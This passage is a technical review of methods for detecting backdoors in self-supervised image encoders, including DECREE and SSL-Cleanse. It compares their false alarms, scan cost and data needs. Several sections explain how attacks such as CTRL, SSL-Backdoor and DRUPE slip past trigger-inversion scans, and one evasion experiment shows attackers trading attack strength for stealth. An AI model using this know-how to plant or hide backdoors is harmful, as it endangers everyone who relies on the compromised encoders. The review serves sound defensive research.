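The false-positive counts in the main table also vary less than chance would predict. Within each dataset, the six counts differ by at most one. If every clean encoder independently had the same chance of a false alarm, we would expect counts out of 50 to vary by two or three in either direction. Under this binomial model, the probability of such even counts in both datasets is less than 1 in 10,000.

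This could have an ordinary explanation. For example, if Zheng and colleagues used the same 50 random seeds or image samples in each group, the same few might have caused false alarms every time. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check. Whatever the reason, the encoders may not be independent, and the confidence intervals for SSL-Cleanse are only approximate.

### How often an alarm is right

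Half of the encoders in the SSL-Cleanse test had a backdoor, as did three quarters of those in the DECREE test. Backdoors are presumably much rarer among encoders that people download, though nobody knows how rare. A larger share of alarms are false when backdoors are rarer.

Suppose a share p of encoders has a backdoor, and a detector flags a share d of backdoored encoders and a share f of clean ones. The probability that a flagged encoder really has a backdoor is then

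p · d / [ p · d + (1 − p) · f ]

If 100 of 10,000 encoders (1 percent) had a backdoor, SSL-Cleanse would detect 75 of them and wrongly flag about 1,221 of the 9,900 clean encoders, so only about 6 percent of the encoders it flagged would have a backdoor. DECREE would detect 99 and wrongly flag about 178, so about 36 percent of the encoders it flagged would have one.

| Share of encoders with a backdoor | SSL-Cleanse alarms that are right | DECREE alarms that are right |
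|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 1% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

An alarm from SSL-Cleanse is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 14 percent of encoders are backdoored. For DECREE, the threshold is about 1.8 percent.

The estimate that 36 percent of DECREE's alarms are correct is very uncertain because it depends on just two false positives. Across the confidence interval for DECREE's false-positive rate, the estimate ranges from 14 to 67 percent. The corresponding range for SSL-Cleanse is only 5 to 7 percent.

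The calculation also assumes that all the backdoors are like those in each test. If most of the backdoors in a collection were weak or pervasive, DECREE would raise fewer correct alarms but just as many false ones. The table is therefore a poor guide to choosing between the two methods, which their designers tested on different attacks.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure if few encoders were backdoored. With 1 percent of encoders backdoored, SSL-Cleanse would be about 88 percent accurate, but a detector that labeled every encoder clean would be 99 percent accurate while detecting no backdoors.

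An alarm is still informative when backdoors are rare. If 1 percent of encoders are backdoored, an alarm from SSL-Cleanse raises the probability of a backdoor to about 6 percent, and one from DECREE raises it to about 36 percent. This may be enough to justify inspecting the encoder more closely, or using another one if a good alternative exists. But a platform that removed every flagged encoder would mostly remove clean ones.

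A clean verdict from SSL-Cleanse would also lower the chance that an encoder has a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. A clean verdict from DECREE would lower it to about 0.01 percent, provided that every backdoor was as strong as those in its test.

The defender could reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter cut-off, but might then miss some backdoored encoders. Zheng and colleagues' detection tables for SSL-Cleanse use only an Anomaly Index cut-off of 2. Without the individual index values, we can't tell how many of the 450 correct detections would remain at a cut-off of 3. Scanning the same encoder again may not help much, since the scan could flag a clean encoder that really is sensitive to a small trigger every time.

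### Later tests of DECREE

Other researchers have since used DECREE as a baseline, with much poorer results. In 2026, Jin and colleagues ran it on ten clean and ten backdoored ResNet-50 models that started from label-trained ImageNet weights, and it flagged none of the 20.

The method in *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual triggered images, so they compared it with DECREE and other detectors on how well each separated triggered images from clean ones. DECREE was designed to give one verdict per encoder, and they don't explain how they adapted it to this task.

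The evaluation covered seven attacks, including three that Feng and colleagues did not test. BLTO poisons the training data with an optimized trigger. In DRUPE, the attacker controls the training and makes the embeddings of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of clean ones. BadCLIP attacks CLIP with adversarial noise as the trigger.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Triggered images that DECREE caught | Flagged images that had a trigger |
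|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 51.2% | 0.1% | 41.2% |
| CTRL | 63.6% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| BLTO | 87.2% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 95.2% | 76.7% | 97.4% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 0.1% | 42.8% |
| DRUPE | 99.8% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 68.1% | 74.5% |

The adapted version did well only against the Carlini and Terzis attack. For CTRL, BLTO and BadCLIP, it caught more than half of the triggered images but also flagged many clean ones. If half of the test images were triggered, as the results for the other detectors suggest, it flagged about 37 percent of clean images for CTRL, 35 percent for BLTO and 23 percent for BadCLIP, compared with about 2 percent for the Carlini and Terzis attack.

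The BadEncoder result seems to contradict the 2023 test, in which DECREE caught every encoder that Feng and colleagues had backdoored with BadEncoder's code. The difference may be due to the encoder Chen and colleagues used, which had a success rate of 84.1 percent, well below the earlier 99 percent requirement. A trigger that leaves about one image in six unaffected may not bring a batch of embeddings close enough together for DECREE's search to find it. The adaptation of DECREE could also explain the result. In 2023, DECREE failed to detect CTRL, yet the adapted version caught more of CTRL's triggered images than of BadEncoder's, the reverse of what we would expect from the original method.

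We therefore can't convert these figures into a detection rate or a false-positive rate for encoders. Measuring both would require running the original DECREE on many clean and backdoored encoders, including some with attack success rates between 50 and 99 percent.

Zheng and colleagues state that DECREE's accuracy against SSL-Backdoor and CTRL is about 50 percent, and cite Feng and colleagues for its failure. Feng and colleagues report no such percentage, only that the inverted triggers had a PL1-norm of about 0.23 for both attacks, more than twice the cut-off. DECREE would score 50 percent if it called every encoder clean in a test where half of them were, so Zheng and colleagues may have inferred the figure from those norms instead of measuring it separately.

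## Time, data and access that a scan needs

A DECREE scan of a CIFAR-10 encoder takes 15 to 20 seconds, and an SSL-Cleanse scan of an ImageNet-100 encoder takes about 20 minutes. SSL-Cleanse also needs many more unlabeled images.

### Scan times

In 2023, Feng and colleagues timed DECREE, Neural Cleanse and ABS on ten backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders for each of two networks. The attacker's target was a house-number digit, so the two label-based scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, first needed a house-number classifier. The table gives the average times in minutes.

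| Network | Training the classifier | Neural Cleanse | ABS | DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.66 | 4.75 | 2.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet34 | 63.99 | 9.71 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

On ResNet18, DECREE was 11 times as fast as ABS and 18 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. On ResNet34, it was 17 and 29 times as fast. The paper's text instead gives a range of 6 to 30 times. The 6 probably comes from rounding, since Feng and colleagues report 2 to 10 minutes for the older scanners and 15 to 20 seconds for DECREE, and 2 minutes is six times 20 seconds.

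These ratios leave out the time for training the classifier. With it included, DECREE is 210 to 270 times as fast, but that advantage depends on the downstream task. In another test, training took 60 minutes for house numbers and 15 for STL-10. A defender who already has a classifier can skip this step.

Feng and colleagues attribute DECREE's speed to inverting one trigger per encoder instead of scanning every label. This explanation fits Neural Cleanse, which took about 29 seconds for each of the ten labels on ResNet18, while DECREE took 16 seconds for its single trigger. Neural Cleanse also took longer on traffic signs, which have 43 labels, than on house numbers (16.1 minutes compared with 5.4). ABS took about 3 minutes on either task, so the number of labels explains little of the gap between ABS and DECREE.

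Zheng and colleagues report that SSL-Cleanse took roughly 20 minutes using 10 percent of the ImageNet-100 training data, on two Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. Repairing a backdoored encoder took another 7 minutes.

SSL-Cleanse's 20 minutes is about 77 times DECREE's 0.26 minutes, but the two times come from different image collections and possibly very different hardware. Feng and colleagues don't name the graphics card they used for DECREE, and their guide to the code lists only software versions. They also give no times for their ImageNet and CLIP encoders, which would have been more comparable to the SSL-Cleanse test.

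### What each extra cluster costs

The number of searches is easier to compare. DECREE's scan time is roughly

S · N · g

where S is the number of search steps, N is the number of images per step, and g is the time it takes to run one image through the encoder and compute the gradient. For SSL-Cleanse, the time is roughly

M · e + C + 2K · S · N · g

M is the number of unlabeled images, e is the time to embed one image, C is the time for clustering, and K is the number of clusters. S and N may differ between the methods. The factor is 2K because each cluster has two triggers.

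If the 200 searches for 100 clusters took up all 20 minutes, each took 6 seconds. The searches may be this short because, in Zheng and colleagues' pseudocode, each step stamps only one image per trigger, whereas DECREE stamps a batch of 128. The searches are independent, so a defender with several graphics cards can divide the clusters among them.

Clustering adds work before the first search starts. A defender who tries every K from 10 to 150 must run K-means 141 times and compute a silhouette score for each result. The score requires the distance between every pair of embeddings. Ten percent of ImageNet-100, about 12,700 images, gives about 81 million pairs, and doubling the number of images would quadruple that.

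The embeddings and their distances do not depend on K, so the defender can compute them once, but the pseudocode embeds the images again for every candidate. A program that followed it literally would need at least 1.8 million passes through the encoder for this step, instead of 12,700.

A method can invert many triggers without being slow. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) scans CLIP classifiers in which a small added network adjusts the captions. It inverts a trigger for each of 50 candidate classes, but each search takes only 32 steps on batches of 32 images. The whole scan stamps about 50,000 images, roughly as many as a single DECREE search with 400 steps and batches of 128. Each search can be short partly because it fixes the maximum pixel change in advance and does not have to shrink a mask. But the method needs a list of possible target classes, which a defender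 scanning a bare encoder does not have.

### Larger images and larger encoders

A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Running an encoder on it usually takes less than 49 times as much compute, because encoders for large images shrink them in the first few layers.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks individual images and does not invert triggers, but its timings show how computing time varies with the encoder. It embeds about 190 partly masked copies of each image, whatever the encoder. On an RTX 4090, this took 0.031 seconds for a ResNet18 with small images and 0.219 seconds, or 7 times as long, for a CLIP ResNet50. It took 3.225 seconds, or 104 times as long as the ResNet18, for the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. That encoder is a large vision transformer that takes 336-by-336 images.

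If DECREE's time rose by the same factors, its 16 seconds would become just under 2 minutes for the CLIP encoder and 27 minutes for the LLaVA encoder. These rough estimates may be too high. ResNet34 has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet18, and Neural Cleanse and ABS took twice as long on it, but DECREE took only 27 percent longer. Much of its 16 seconds may therefore go to steps, such as loading data, that would take no longer with a larger encoder.

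Memory can also limit a scan, because computing a gradient requires storing the intermediate results of the encoder's layers for every image in the batch. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which tests DECREE on two CLIP vision transformers, reports reducing the batch size to 128 for the larger one, probably for this reason. It still describes DECREE as computationally lightweight, because the search does not retrain the encoder. The same experiments compare each suspect encoder with a clean one of the same architecture, so they require a second scan and a reference encoder that the defender trusts.

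A scan runs once, whereas a method that checks individual images adds time to every prediction. BackdoorIDS takes 0.031 seconds per image, so checking 500 images takes as long as a DECREE scan of a small encoder. *TrojanDec* (2025) reports 1.9 milliseconds per image on an A100. At that speed, the same total time would cover about 8,000 images. These times come from different hardware, but a busy service would process either number of images quickly.

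### How many images, and from where

Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 shadow images, but as few as 50 gave nearly the same average PL1-norm for backdoored encoders (0.034 instead of 0.037).

This stability is unsurprising because the attacker's trigger works on almost any image. In a clean encoder, a change that works on 50 images should be easier to find than one that works on 1,000, so the inverted trigger could be smaller. With very few images, some clean encoders might therefore fall below the cut-off of 0.1. The experiment with 50 images included only backdoored encoders, so it does not measure this risk.

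The shadow images need not come from the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR-10 encoders with STL-10 images, and the PL1-norm still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. This is evidence against Huang and colleagues' claim that DECREE depends too much on training data to suit third-party encoders. STL-10 is a close substitute, though, because it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

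Feng and colleagues also count their CLIP tests as scans without the pre-training data, because OpenAI has not released that data. But they had fine-tuned those encoders on ImageNet, which is also the only collection of large images that the guide to their code lists for scanning. If they took the shadow images for the CLIP scans from ImageNet, those images were not entirely new to the encoders.

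Variety in the shadow images probably matters more than their source. If they were all chest X-rays, a general-purpose encoder might give them such similar embeddings that the scan would find a small trigger even without a backdoor.

SSL-Cleanse needs enough images to form meaningful clusters, including images from the attacker's target class. Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of data in tests on BYOL encoders, with 50 clean encoders and 50 backdoored by the CTRL attack for each dataset.

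| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Caught | False positives | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 28 | 7 | 82% | 38 | 6 |
| 8% | 79% | 37 | 8 | 83% | 40 | 7 |
| 10% | 80% | 38 | 8 | 85% | 43 | 8 |

Even 5 percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, 50 times DECREE's smallest sample. For ImageNet-100, the same share is about 6,350.

More data helped SSL-Cleanse catch backdoored encoders, but false positives also rose slightly on both datasets. The only large improvement came on CIFAR-10, where increasing the share of data from 5 to 8 percent raised the number caught from 28 to 37. The other increases in data changed the number caught by one to three encoders, which could easily be chance. The final gain on CIFAR-10, from 79 to 80 percent, is also smaller than the unexplained difference between this 80 percent and the 82 percent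 in Zheng and colleagues' main results.

The number of images per cluster does not explain the difference in accuracy between the datasets. With one cluster per class, 5 percent of the data gives 250 images per cluster on CIFAR-10 and about 64 on ImageNet-100, yet accuracy was higher on ImageNet-100.

Zheng and colleagues say the defender's images may come from outside the training set, but this experiment used only subsets of the training data. An outside collection could lack the target class, so the STL-10 result for DECREE doesn't apply to SSL-Cleanse.

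### Why the scan needs the encoder's weights

Both searches have to know how a small change in the trigger would affect the embeddings. For DECREE's pattern t, the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂t = Σₚ (1 − m) · Jₚᵀ gₚ

The vector gₚ describes how the loss changes with the embedding of stamped image p, and the defender can compute it from the embeddings alone. Jₚ contains the derivative of every number in that embedding with respect to every pixel value. Computing Jₚ exactly requires the encoder's weights, because backpropagation works backward through the encoder's layers.

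DECREE and SSL-Cleanse need an encoder's weights, which a defender has after downloading the encoder. Neither method can run as designed for a customer who uses the encoder through an API, sending images to a company's server and receiving embeddings. The company could scan the encoder itself or give an outside auditor access. Jindal and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the customer receives the weights from the training provider and passes them to a security firm.

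In principle, the customer could estimate the gradient by changing one trigger value at a time and requesting new embeddings. A CIFAR-10 trigger has 4,096 values, so one step with a batch of 128 images would take about 524,000 queries, and 400 steps would take 210 million. For a 224-by-224 image, the total would be about 10 billion queries.

Methods that don't use gradients need fewer queries. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers in classifiers by simulated annealing, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. With 10,000 steps and batches of 32, it evaluates about 320,000 images per label, which took about a minute or less on one V100 card. An encoder version could use the average similarity of embeddings as its score, but success on classifiers does not show that this version would find triggers in an encoder. It would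 fail if the service returned only a class name, because it would have no embeddings to compare.

### Training a detector on thousands of encoders

MNTD, which Jia and colleagues tried to adapt to encoders, has nearly the opposite requirements. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* to detect a backdoored classifier using only its outputs on ten specially optimized inputs, so it can work through an API. But they first had to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored classifiers.

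Preparation takes up almost all of the time. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it took about 14 hours, at 12 seconds per training model. Each check then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so the total time, including preparation, would be lower than Neural Cleanse's after about 860 classifiers.

Encoders take much longer to train. At Feng and colleagues' figure of 48 hours per backdoored encoder, training 2,048 of them would take more than 11 years on one machine, and training as many clean ones would double that if each took as long. Even if inverting a trigger took half an hour per encoder, the defender would have to check about 393,000 encoders before MNTD saved any time.

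A smaller set might be enough. Xu and colleagues got good results on classifiers with 128 models of each kind, which would lower the break-even point to about 25,000 encoders. Their training models could also be much weaker than the ones they checked. On CIFAR-10, the clean training models were 39 percent accurate, and the clean models under test were 61 percent accurate. A defender might therefore be able to use encoders that train in far less than 48 hours. But when Jia and colleagues tried the method with 200 encoders of each kind, it did barely better than chance, which suggests that results on classifiers are a poor guide to how many encoders it would need.

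The defender might also have to repeat the preparation for different kinds of encoder. MNTD joins the ten outputs into one input for its detector, so a detector built for ResNet18's usual 512-number embeddings could not take the 2,048-number embeddings of a standard ResNet50.

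## Backdoors that inversion misses, and what has been tried instead

DECREE works best when the attacker's trigger is a small patch that gives almost every image the same embedding. In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested it on two attacks that don't fit this description, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor. The inverted triggers had PL1-norms of about 0.23, more than twice the cut-off of 0.1, so DECREE missed both backdoors.

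Raising the cut-off enough to catch CTRL and SSL-Backdoor would also flag all the clean encoders in the examples that Feng and colleagues show. The triggers inverted from those encoders had PL1-norms of 0.11 to 0.19.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

Feng and colleagues attribute the CTRL result to its pervasive trigger. DECREE measures how much of the image the trigger replaces, and even a faint pattern adds up when it covers every pixel. The stamp changes a pixel x by a(t − x), where t is the pattern's value and a is the share of the pixel that the pattern replaces. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the pattern can differ from a medium-gray pixel by at most 0.5, so shifting that pixel by δ requires

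a ≥ 2δ

Shifting every pixel of a gray image by 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, therefore requires a = 0.1 everywhere. The PL1-norm is then already at the cut-off of 0.1.

SSL-Cleanse runs a separate search that penalizes the pattern's norm instead of the mask's size, and it detected 81 percent of the CTRL encoders. A repair experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some evidence that this search finds something related to the real trigger. They retrained each backdoored encoder to give an image the same embedding with and without the inverted trigger, then tested it with the attacker's trigger. For CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the attack success rate fell from 81.8 to 1.2 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 80.7 to 79.6 percent. The success rate after repair was below 2 percent in all six CTRL groups.

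Training the encoder to ignore the inverted trigger also made the real trigger less effective, which suggests that the two exploit related weaknesses. But retraining alone can weaken a backdoor, and the main results don't include a run without inverted triggers for comparison. The repair also needs a trigger that the detector has flagged, so it can't help with the encoders that SSL-Cleanse misses.

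### Searching for triggers outside pixel space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, start from a broader definition of a trigger. They treat it as a small change to some description of the image, which need not be its pixels. For example, a regular wave pattern can change all 1,024 pixels in one color channel of a CIFAR-10 image. If we describe the channel as a sum of 1,024 standard waves, the same pattern may change only one number. In UNICORN's formula, the triggered image is

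x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t )

Here, φ converts the image into the other description, the mask m and pattern t apply to the converted image, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary stamp that Neural Cleanse uses.

The defender doesn't know which description the attacker used, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another as φ⁻¹ while it optimizes the mask and pattern. By default, the mask may cover at most 10 percent of the converted image. Converting an image and then converting it back must nearly reproduce it, and the triggered image must look similar to the original.

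With so much freedom, the search could find an ordinary weakness of the network instead of a planted trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore add a constraint based on the model's internal activations. They take a small part of the activations from a triggered image, combine it with the remaining activations from a different, clean image, and require the model to still predict the target label. A real backdoor should pass this test because its trigger overrides the rest of the image. In one experiment, the inverted triggers had an average success rate of 94 percent with the constraint and 65 percent without it.

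UNICORN normally searches for one trigger per label. To use it on an encoder, Wang and colleagues replaced each label with one reference image from a candidate target class, and searched for a trigger that moves the embeddings of other images toward the reference image's embedding. They tested this on CIFAR-10 encoders that BadEncoder had backdoored with a white patch, and UNICORN recovered a similar patch in the same corner. The table gives the success rates of both triggers in downstream STL-10 classifiers.

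| Target class | Attacker's trigger | Inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Truck | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Horse | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Average | 97.9% | 97.0% |

This version needs no labeled training set, but the defender has to guess the target. Like SSL-Cleanse, it can miss a target that the defender's images don't include. DECREE doesn't need this guess, and it already detects white-patch backdoors of this type.

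The encoder experiment also included no pervasive triggers and no clean encoders, so it doesn't show whether UNICORN can find CTRL's trigger, or how often it would find an equally effective trigger in a clean encoder. The constraint on internal activations is written in terms of a classifier's prediction, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to an encoder.

The evidence for other kinds of trigger comes from classifiers with labels. Wang and colleagues compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on 20 clean classifiers and, for each kind of trigger, 20 backdoored ones. When the trigger was a color filter over the whole image, UNICORN detected all 20 backdoored classifiers and Neural Cleanse detected 2. When the trigger slightly warped the image, UNICORN detected 18 and Neural Cleanse detected 8. Each method wrongly flagged one clean classifier.

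Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported less favorable results in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. They tested whether inversion methods could identify the attacker's target label in CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each attack, they trained ten classifiers with different targets and ran each method five times per classifier. UNICORN found the right label in every trial for a patch trigger and in 86 percent of trials for image warping. It found the right label in only 34 percent of trials for BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of color levels in the image. For an attack that uses a different trigger for each image, it was right in 18 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

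The BppAttack result does not necessarily contradict the UNICORN paper, which reports a 99 percent success rate for the inverted trigger on the same dataset and network. A flexible search may find effective triggers for several labels, and a high success rate for one label is then weak evidence that the attacker chose it. The same problem could arise with reference images for an encoder.

UNICORN is also slow. Xu and colleagues report that their own method, BTI-DBF, took about 60 seconds and was more than 20 times as fast. BTI-DBF first looks for a mask on the classifier's internal features that separates those needed for correct predictions from the rest. It then trains a network to alter images so that the needed features stay the same while the others change as much as possible. This avoids searching label by label. BTI-DBF found the right target in 98 to 100 percent of trials for all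 six attacks.

The method does not search for a target, which would suit encoders, but its first step requires clean, correctly labeled images. Clusters of unlabeled images might replace the labels, as in SSL-Cleanse, but clustering errors would then affect which features the method treats as normal. Xu and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their target-label test included only backdoored ones.

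DECREE also assumes that all images carry the same trigger. Feng and colleagues tried to plant two backdoors that break this assumption, one using image warping and the other using a different faint pattern for each image. On STL-10, which has ten classes, the success rates were 10.2 and 10.0 percent, no better than chance, compared with 99.7 percent for BadEncoder's usual patch. Feng and colleagues conclude that such triggers are hard to plant in self-supervised encoders, but their experiment supports this only for the one attack procedure they adapted. Because neither backdoor worked, we also can't tell whether DECREE would detect a working backdoor of this kind.

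### Triggers that move only some images

SSL-Backdoor uses a patch, so the shape of its trigger should not be a problem for DECREE. It is still difficult to detect because only images of the target category carry the patch during training. The encoder never sees the patch on an image from another category, such as a cat, so the patch may outweigh the cat in some images and not in others.

A simple model shows how much this matters to DECREE. Suppose the trigger moves a share s of images to exactly the same point and has no effect on the others, whose similarity to all other images stays at an ordinary 0.22. Ignoring the pairing of each image with itself, the average similarity is

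s² + 0.22 · (1 − s²)

The highest success rate that Zheng and colleagues measured for SSL-Backdoor was s = 0.48, which gives an average of 0.40. Their highest for CTRL was s = 0.82, which gives an average of 0.74. DECREE requires an average of 0.99, which the attacker's trigger reaches only if s is at least 0.994.

In real embeddings, images that a classifier assigns to the same class don't all lie at one point, which usually makes the constraint even harder to meet. Moving the remaining images is then much like inverting a trigger for a clean encoder, which would explain the PL1-norm of 0.23.

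CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, but it also fails on too many images to meet the constraint. Feng and colleagues' result doesn't show how much each of these contributes to DECREE missing CTRL, so changing how DECREE measures the trigger's size might not be enough to catch it.

Feng and colleagues give a different reason why their method misses SSL-Backdoor. They measured an attack success rate below 10 percent and argue that such a weak backdoor falls outside their threat model, which they say requires a rate above 99 percent. But the paper's description of the threat model mentions only fixed triggers that work on all classes other than the target. The 99 percent requirement appears in the test setup, as a rule for choosing encoders.

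Other researchers measured much higher success rates, with 32 to 48 percent in Zheng and colleagues' encoders and 33 to 53 percent in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. One of Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 encoders also had a 38 percent success rate on traffic signs.

Different training methods may help explain why these results disagree. In the original SSL-Backdoor experiments, Saha and colleagues' averages correspond to 29 percent of patched images for BYOL encoders and 9 percent for MoCo encoders, so a rate below 10 percent is plausible for some methods. Feng and colleagues don't name the training method or dataset they used for this attack, so we can't check whether the method explains their figure. Training method can't fully explain the disagreement, because Zheng and colleagues measured 35 to 38 percent with MoCo v2.

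Most of the evidence suggests that the backdoor works on roughly a third to a half of images. That is weak by BadEncoder's standards, but DECREE's miss still matters because a defender would have good reason to reject an encoder in which a patch can redirect a third of images. However, Feng and colleagues measured the PL1-norm of 0.23 on an encoder with a much weaker backdoor than most of those in the other studies. The model above suggests that DECREE would miss the stronger ones too, but their experiment doesn't test this.

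SSL-Cleanse tolerates images that don't respond to the trigger, but it still caught only 69 percent of the SSL-Backdoor encoders.

DECREE did detect CorruptEncoder, which also works through poisoned training images alone. Feng and colleagues describe it as an attack with a patch trigger and a high success rate, so it resembles BadEncoder in the respects that matter for DECREE, even though the attacker doesn't control the training. The margin was small, however. The inverted trigger's PL1-norm was about 0.08, and a trigger a quarter larger would have reached the cut-off. The paper gives only this approximate value and not the number of encoders tested, so the result doesn't establish a detection rate.

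### Backdoors trained to evade the scan

An attacker who controls training and knows how DECREE works can try to make the inverted trigger larger. Feng and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, using four levels of evasion. The table gives the average over ten encoders for each level, where zero is the ordinary attack.

| Evasion level | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | L1 norm of inverted trigger | PL1-norm |
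|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 172 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 259 | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 430 | 0.140 |
| 2.0 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 847 | 0.276 |

(The main text names a house-number digit as the target, while the appendix names a truck from STL-10. The appendix is probably right, because the main text gives the success rate on STL-10, which has no digits.)

At the two highest levels, the average PL1-norm is above the cut-off, so DECREE would typically classify the encoder as clean. At the highest level, the inverted trigger is even larger than those from the clean encoders in the paper's examples. Feng and colleagues emphasize that the attack also becomes less effective, with its success rate falling to 70 percent at the lower of these two levels and 31 percent at the higher. They conclude that an attacker would find it difficult to evade DECREE and keep a high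 success rate.

The protection is weaker than this suggests. A straight line between the two middle rows crosses the cut-off at a success rate of about 87 percent, and even the measured rate of 70 percent is well above the rates reported for SSL-Backdoor. The evasion also lowers accuracy on clean images by about four percentage points, but a buyer without a clean version of the encoder to compare probably wouldn't notice.

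The averages also don't show the results for individual encoders. At level 0.5, the average PL1-norm of 0.084 is close enough to the cut-off that some of the ten encoders may have exceeded it. Those encoders would have evaded DECREE while having an attack success rate of perhaps 90 percent or more.

The trade-off did not hold in later work. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) report in *DeDe* that DECREE missed a DRUPE backdoor whose success rate was at least 96 percent.

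DRUPE, which disguises the embeddings of triggered images, shows that a strong attack need not produce the dense area that DECREE is designed to detect. The embeddings of triggered images only have to fall in the target class's region, and they can be as varied there as those of the class's ordinary images. DECREE's constraint of 0.99 is much stricter than the classifier requires.

Hou and colleagues report one verdict per attack and no PL1-norms, so their result shows that evasion is possible but not how often it works. In the same comparison, DECREE correctly flagged the encoders backdoored by BadEncoder and by Carlini and Terzis's attack. The CLIP encoder used for Carlini and Terzis's attack was a vision transformer, a design that Feng and colleagues had not tested.

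SSL-Cleanse might do better against DRUPE because it doesn't require nearly identical embeddings, but Zheng and colleagues tested it only on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. An attacker who knew about SSL-Cleanse could try to evade it too, and the SSL-Cleanse paper includes no test of such an attack.

### Scanning a CLIP classifier with known classes

Jindal and colleagues' CLIP-Inspector applies trigger inversion to a CLIP classifier after prompt tuning, which adapts the classifier by adjusting its captions. The backdoor may depend on the small network that adjusts the captions, so scanning the original image encoder might not reveal it.

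The searches use images from outside the classifier's normal task, so the customer doesn't need the provider's training images. Such images may also make the result easier to interpret. If none of them shows a truck, then trucks already in the images can't explain why a small change makes the classifier label nearly all of them "truck". However, the classifier has to assign even an unfamiliar image to one of its classes, and it may favor some classes for such images even without a backdoor.

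The search limits only how much each pixel can change, so it allows a faint pattern across the whole image. This avoids the size problem that DECREE has with pervasive triggers.

CLIP-Inspector needs a list of classes, so it doesn't replace a scan of the encoder alone. It is better suited to a customer who has bought a finished classifier and wants to check it before use.

### Checking images one at a time

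Another approach is to check each image that reaches the encoder instead of scanning the encoder itself. DeDe (Hou et al.) does this by trying to reconstruct the image from its embedding. The defender uses unlabeled images to train a decoder, which receives each image's embedding and a few small visible pieces of the image and learns to fill in the rest.

Suppose the encoder has a backdoor that gives a triggered cat the embedding of an airplane. The decoder then receives an airplane's embedding with a few pieces of a cat, and its output should look unlike the original image. DeDe measures the mismatch as

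ℓ(x) = ‖ x − h( f(x), v(x) ) ‖²

Here, f(x) is the embedding, v(x) the visible pieces and h the decoder. During training, the decoder usually sees 10 percent of the image. It sees only 1 percent during the check, so it has to rely more on the embedding. DeDe flags an image if the error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

DeDe needs only a mismatch between an image and its embedding. It makes no assumption about the trigger's shape and doesn't require triggered images to have the same embedding. Training changes only the decoder, so the defender doesn't need the encoder's weights. In principle, a customer who receives embeddings through an API could use DeDe too.

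Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on five attacks. They trained the decoder either on images from the dataset used to plant the backdoor or on STL-10 images. The AUC measures how well the error separates triggered images from clean ones. The last two columns give the attack success rate before and after DeDe filtered the training and test images, with 1 percent of the downstream training images poisoned.

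| Attack | AUC, same dataset | AUC, STL-10 | Success rate without DeDe | Success rate with DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 100.0% | 1.3% |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 95.4% | 4.8% |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 100.0% | 2.1% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 98.3% | 30.5% |

DeDe did well against DRUPE, which had evaded DECREE. It was weaker against CTRL and BadCLIP, whose triggers are hard to see. For BadCLIP, the choice of training images made a large difference, and almost a third of the triggered images were still classified as the target class after filtering.

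The CTRL result required special settings. Hou and colleagues let the decoder see 25 percent of each image in training and added embeddings of random noise images to fill the sparse parts of the embedding space. They made these changes because, in their encoder, CTRL's triggered images formed a group far from the clean ones. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would not know to make them.

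Hou and colleagues' description of CTRL also conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found triggered images in the middle of the target class. Trigger strength may explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also found that a very strong trigger moves images back out of the target class. The two groups may also have tested different versions of CTRL, because Hou and colleagues describe it as training the encoder and the classifier together, whereas Li and colleagues' attack only poisons the encoder's training images.

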